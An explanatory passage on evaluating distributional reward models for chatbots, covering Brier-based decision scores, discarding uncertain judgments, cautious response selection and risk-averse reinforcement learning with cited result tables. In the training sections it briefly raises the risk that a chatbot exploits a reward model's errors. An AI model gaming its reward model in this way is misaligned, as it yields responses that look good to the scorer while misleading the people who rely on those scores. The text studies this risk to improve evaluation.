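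The Brier skill score is users' total saving from the forecasts divided by their total saving from perfect forecasts, if all users have the same possible loss and their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Palmer and Richardson extend this to the CRPS by also averaging over different amounts of rain. For ratings, RPS skill combines the savings from four kinds of decision, such as those based on the chance of a 0 or the chance of a rating of at most 1.

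Averaging over every threshold can include decisions nobody would make. Flores and colleagues discuss a 2017 criticism that the Brier score counts thresholds no doctor would consider, and they propose averaging only over a plausible range. For a range of 5% to 20%, an evaluator can replace forecasts below 5% with 5% and those above 20% with 20%, then calculate the ordinary Brier score. In the example with ordinary and risky responses, forecasting the true probabilities then scores 0.088, as does forecasting 1% and 90%, while the other two models score 0.098.

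An evaluator can also plot the losses at each threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes one such plot, the Brier curve, which is scaled so that the area under it is the Brier score. Comparing it with the curve for the best possible choice of thresholds shows which decisions poor calibration harms most.

### Letting DRM decline to judge

Wang and colleagues tested whether DRM's samples could identify its unreliable judgments. For each pair of responses, they estimated the probability p that one response's reward exceeds the other's, and they defined uncertainty as

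U = 1 − |2p − 1|

For a pair of responses, the uncertainty measure is 0 when one response always wins and 1 when each wins half the time. For best-of-N selection, uncertainty was measured as the probability that the runner-up beats the response with the highest mean. The 30% of cases with the greatest uncertainty were then discarded. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

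| Test | Accuracy on all cases | On the 70% kept | On the 30% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB helpfulness, pairs | 80.80% | 88.11% | 64% |
| RMB harmlessness, pairs | 73.97% | 78.52% | 63% |
| PPE mathematics, best-of-N | 50.78% | 56.98% | 36% |
| PPE MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), best-of-N | 60.94% | 62.85% | 56% |
| PPE coding, best-of-N | 69.43% | 70.42% | 67% |

DRM's uncertainty helps identify likely errors on RMB and in mathematics, but it barely helps with coding. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was higher after discarding the most uncertain 20% of cases (63.66%) than after discarding 30%, so DRM was more accurate on the additional 10% than on the cases it kept.

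Whether to discard cases depends on what happens to them next. In 1,000 helpfulness pairs, DRM makes about 192 mistakes, of which 109 are among the 300 discarded pairs. If reviewers always chose correctly, reviewing those 300 pairs would prevent 109 mistakes, compared with about 58 for 300 pairs picked at random. The reviews would then be worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about 2.8 times as much as a review.

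These gains don't show how much the spread itself contributes. The probability p depends on the gap between the two means as well as on the spreads, and an evaluator could also discard pairs with close scores when using a single-number model. An evaluator should therefore compare DRM's rule with one that discards the same number of pairs, choosing those with the smallest gaps between their means.

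The tests also use the benchmarks' designated answers, so they show that DRM's spread signals likely error, but not that it matches how people disagree. A reviewer can correct a wrong sum. But if readers are evenly split between two poems, the correct forecast is 50/50, which is also maximally uncertain, and a reviewer would only add one more opinion. The company might do better to ask the user what kind of poem they want.

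### Choosing the cautious response

Sometimes the system has to choose a response. Wang and colleagues tested a rule for this case that ranks candidates by

μ − 0.4σ

where μ is the mean of DRM's samples and σ is their standard deviation. This rule beat ranking by the mean in all nine comparisons, but by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. With 32 candidates for each PPE prompt, accuracy rose from 57.64% to 57.80%, or about four more correct choices among 2,555 prompts.

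The gain may be small because subtracting a multiple of σ changes the choice only if another candidate has a nearly equal mean and a noticeably smaller spread. The tests also don't measure the main benefit of caution, which is fewer responses that some users hate. A cautious company wants this even if the average rating falls slightly, but a benchmark counts every wrong answer equally.

The rule can work even if the spread is badly calibrated. If every σ were half its correct size, a multiplier of 0.8 would lead to the same choices as 0.4 with the correct values. An evaluator who tunes the multiplier therefore tests whether σ ranks responses usefully, but not whether it predicts how widely ratings vary.

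*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested cautious selection with human raters. Its rule chooses the response with the least disagreement among those with nearly the best risk-adjusted value. Separate raters scored these choices and the responses with the highest estimated mean. The cautious rule's average rating was 8.08, compared with 7.56 for choosing the highest mean, and its average for the worst tenth of prompts was 7.62, compared with 6.73. The table divides the prompts into fifths by how much people disagreed about the response with the highest estimated mean.

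| Disagreement about the usual choice | Change in average rating | Better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.13 | 11 / 80 / 9 |
| Second | +0.24 | 17 / 71 / 12 |
| Middle | +0.45 | 34 / 55 / 11 |
| Fourth | +0.76 | 42 / 50 / 8 |
| Highest fifth | +1.04 | 51 / 45 / 4 |

The higher average is surprising, because no rule can beat choosing the highest mean if the estimated means are correct. Caution must have helped partly by avoiding responses whose means were overestimated. The result supports testing selection rules on people, but it isn't direct evidence for distributional reward models. When several human ratings aren't available, Zou and colleagues estimate disagreement from how much a reward model's score changes when they reword a response. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, and they describe it as a screening signal that isn't fully calibrated.

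### Training a chatbot to avoid low ratings

Caution can also enter a chatbot's training. Hahami and colleagues derive a replacement for the mean reward:

r̃ = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

A smaller β gives more weight to low rewards. If the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β). This reduced form can differ greatly from the full formula when half the raters mark a response 0 and half mark it 4.

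| β | Using the full distribution | Using only the mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −2.00 |

When caution is slight, the mean and variance are enough. At β = 0.5, however, a calculation based only on them gives the response a value two points below the worst possible rating, so the shape of the distribution matters too. The shape is hard to estimate from a few samples, and Hahami and colleagues recommend using the mean and variance alone when only a handful are available. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five samples.

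The formula penalizes uncertain rewards because Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who shifts the distribution towards low values. They also derive a version that adds σ²/(2β), treating an uncertain response as more promising. A developer has to decide which version fits. Hahami and colleagues worry mainly about a chatbot that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so their σ should measure the model's own uncertainty. A developer who wants to avoid offending a minority needs a σ that measures disagreement among people. Calibration matters in both cases, because if σ is half what it should be, the penalty is only a quarter of what it should be.

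Dorka used an exponential penalty of this kind to train a chatbot with QRM. He first trained Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta, on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations from Anthropic. From this starting point he trained two chatbots by reinforcement learning. One received QRM's expected reward, and the other received the average over QRM's quantiles of

−e^(−λr)

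where a larger λ puts more emphasis on low rewards. Dorka then tracked the expected reward and the quantiles at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. The cautious chatbot ended with higher values at these low quantiles and about the same expected reward. He presents the results as curves and does not state the size of the differences. With one chatbot of each kind, the experiment also can't show how much the results vary between training runs.

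The larger problem is that Dorka used QRM both to train the chatbots and to evaluate them. The cautious chatbot was trained to raise QRM's low quantiles, so higher values there show that the training worked. Dorka concludes that this chatbot gives fewer responses that people would find very poor, but no one rated the responses. If QRM's quantiles are wrong, the chatbot may have learned to exploit the errors. To test the claim directly, new raters could score both chatbots' responses to the same prompts, which would show whether the cautious one gets the lowest marks less often.

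### Choosing a decision test

Flores and colleagues suggest choosing a measure by asking whether the threshold is known and whether there is a fixed quota of cases to act on. If reviewers can handle exactly 100 responses a day, only the order of the forecasts matters, and the evaluator can count how many of the top 100 turn out bad. Accuracy is appropriate only when both kinds of mistake are equally serious, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

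| Decision | What to measure | Simple method to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Review when costs are known | Average cost and relative value | Calibrated forecasts from a single-number model |
| Review when costs are uncertain | Brier score over the plausible thresholds | The same forecasts |
| Fill a fixed number of review places | Bad responses among those reviewed | Reviewing the lowest means |
| Decline to judge some pairs | Accuracy at a fixed share of pairs kept | Dropping the pairs with the closest means |
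| Select or train cautiously | New raters' average rating and share of lowest marks | Maximizing the mean |

The evaluator should set the penalty for each kind of error before the test, then apply the threshold those penalties imply to each model's predicted probabilities. Tuning the threshold is a form of recalibration and needs the same precautions. When the goal is to satisfy people, the test should use their ratings as outcomes, not benchmark answers.

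A report should give the decision result alongside a proper score for the same ratings. The model that forecast 1% and 90% had an average cost of 0.60 per response, compared with 1.00 for reviewing everything, but its Brier score was 0.145, worse than the 0.098 for a constant forecast. A company with a 10% threshold could use this model as it is, but one with different costs should recalibrate it first.
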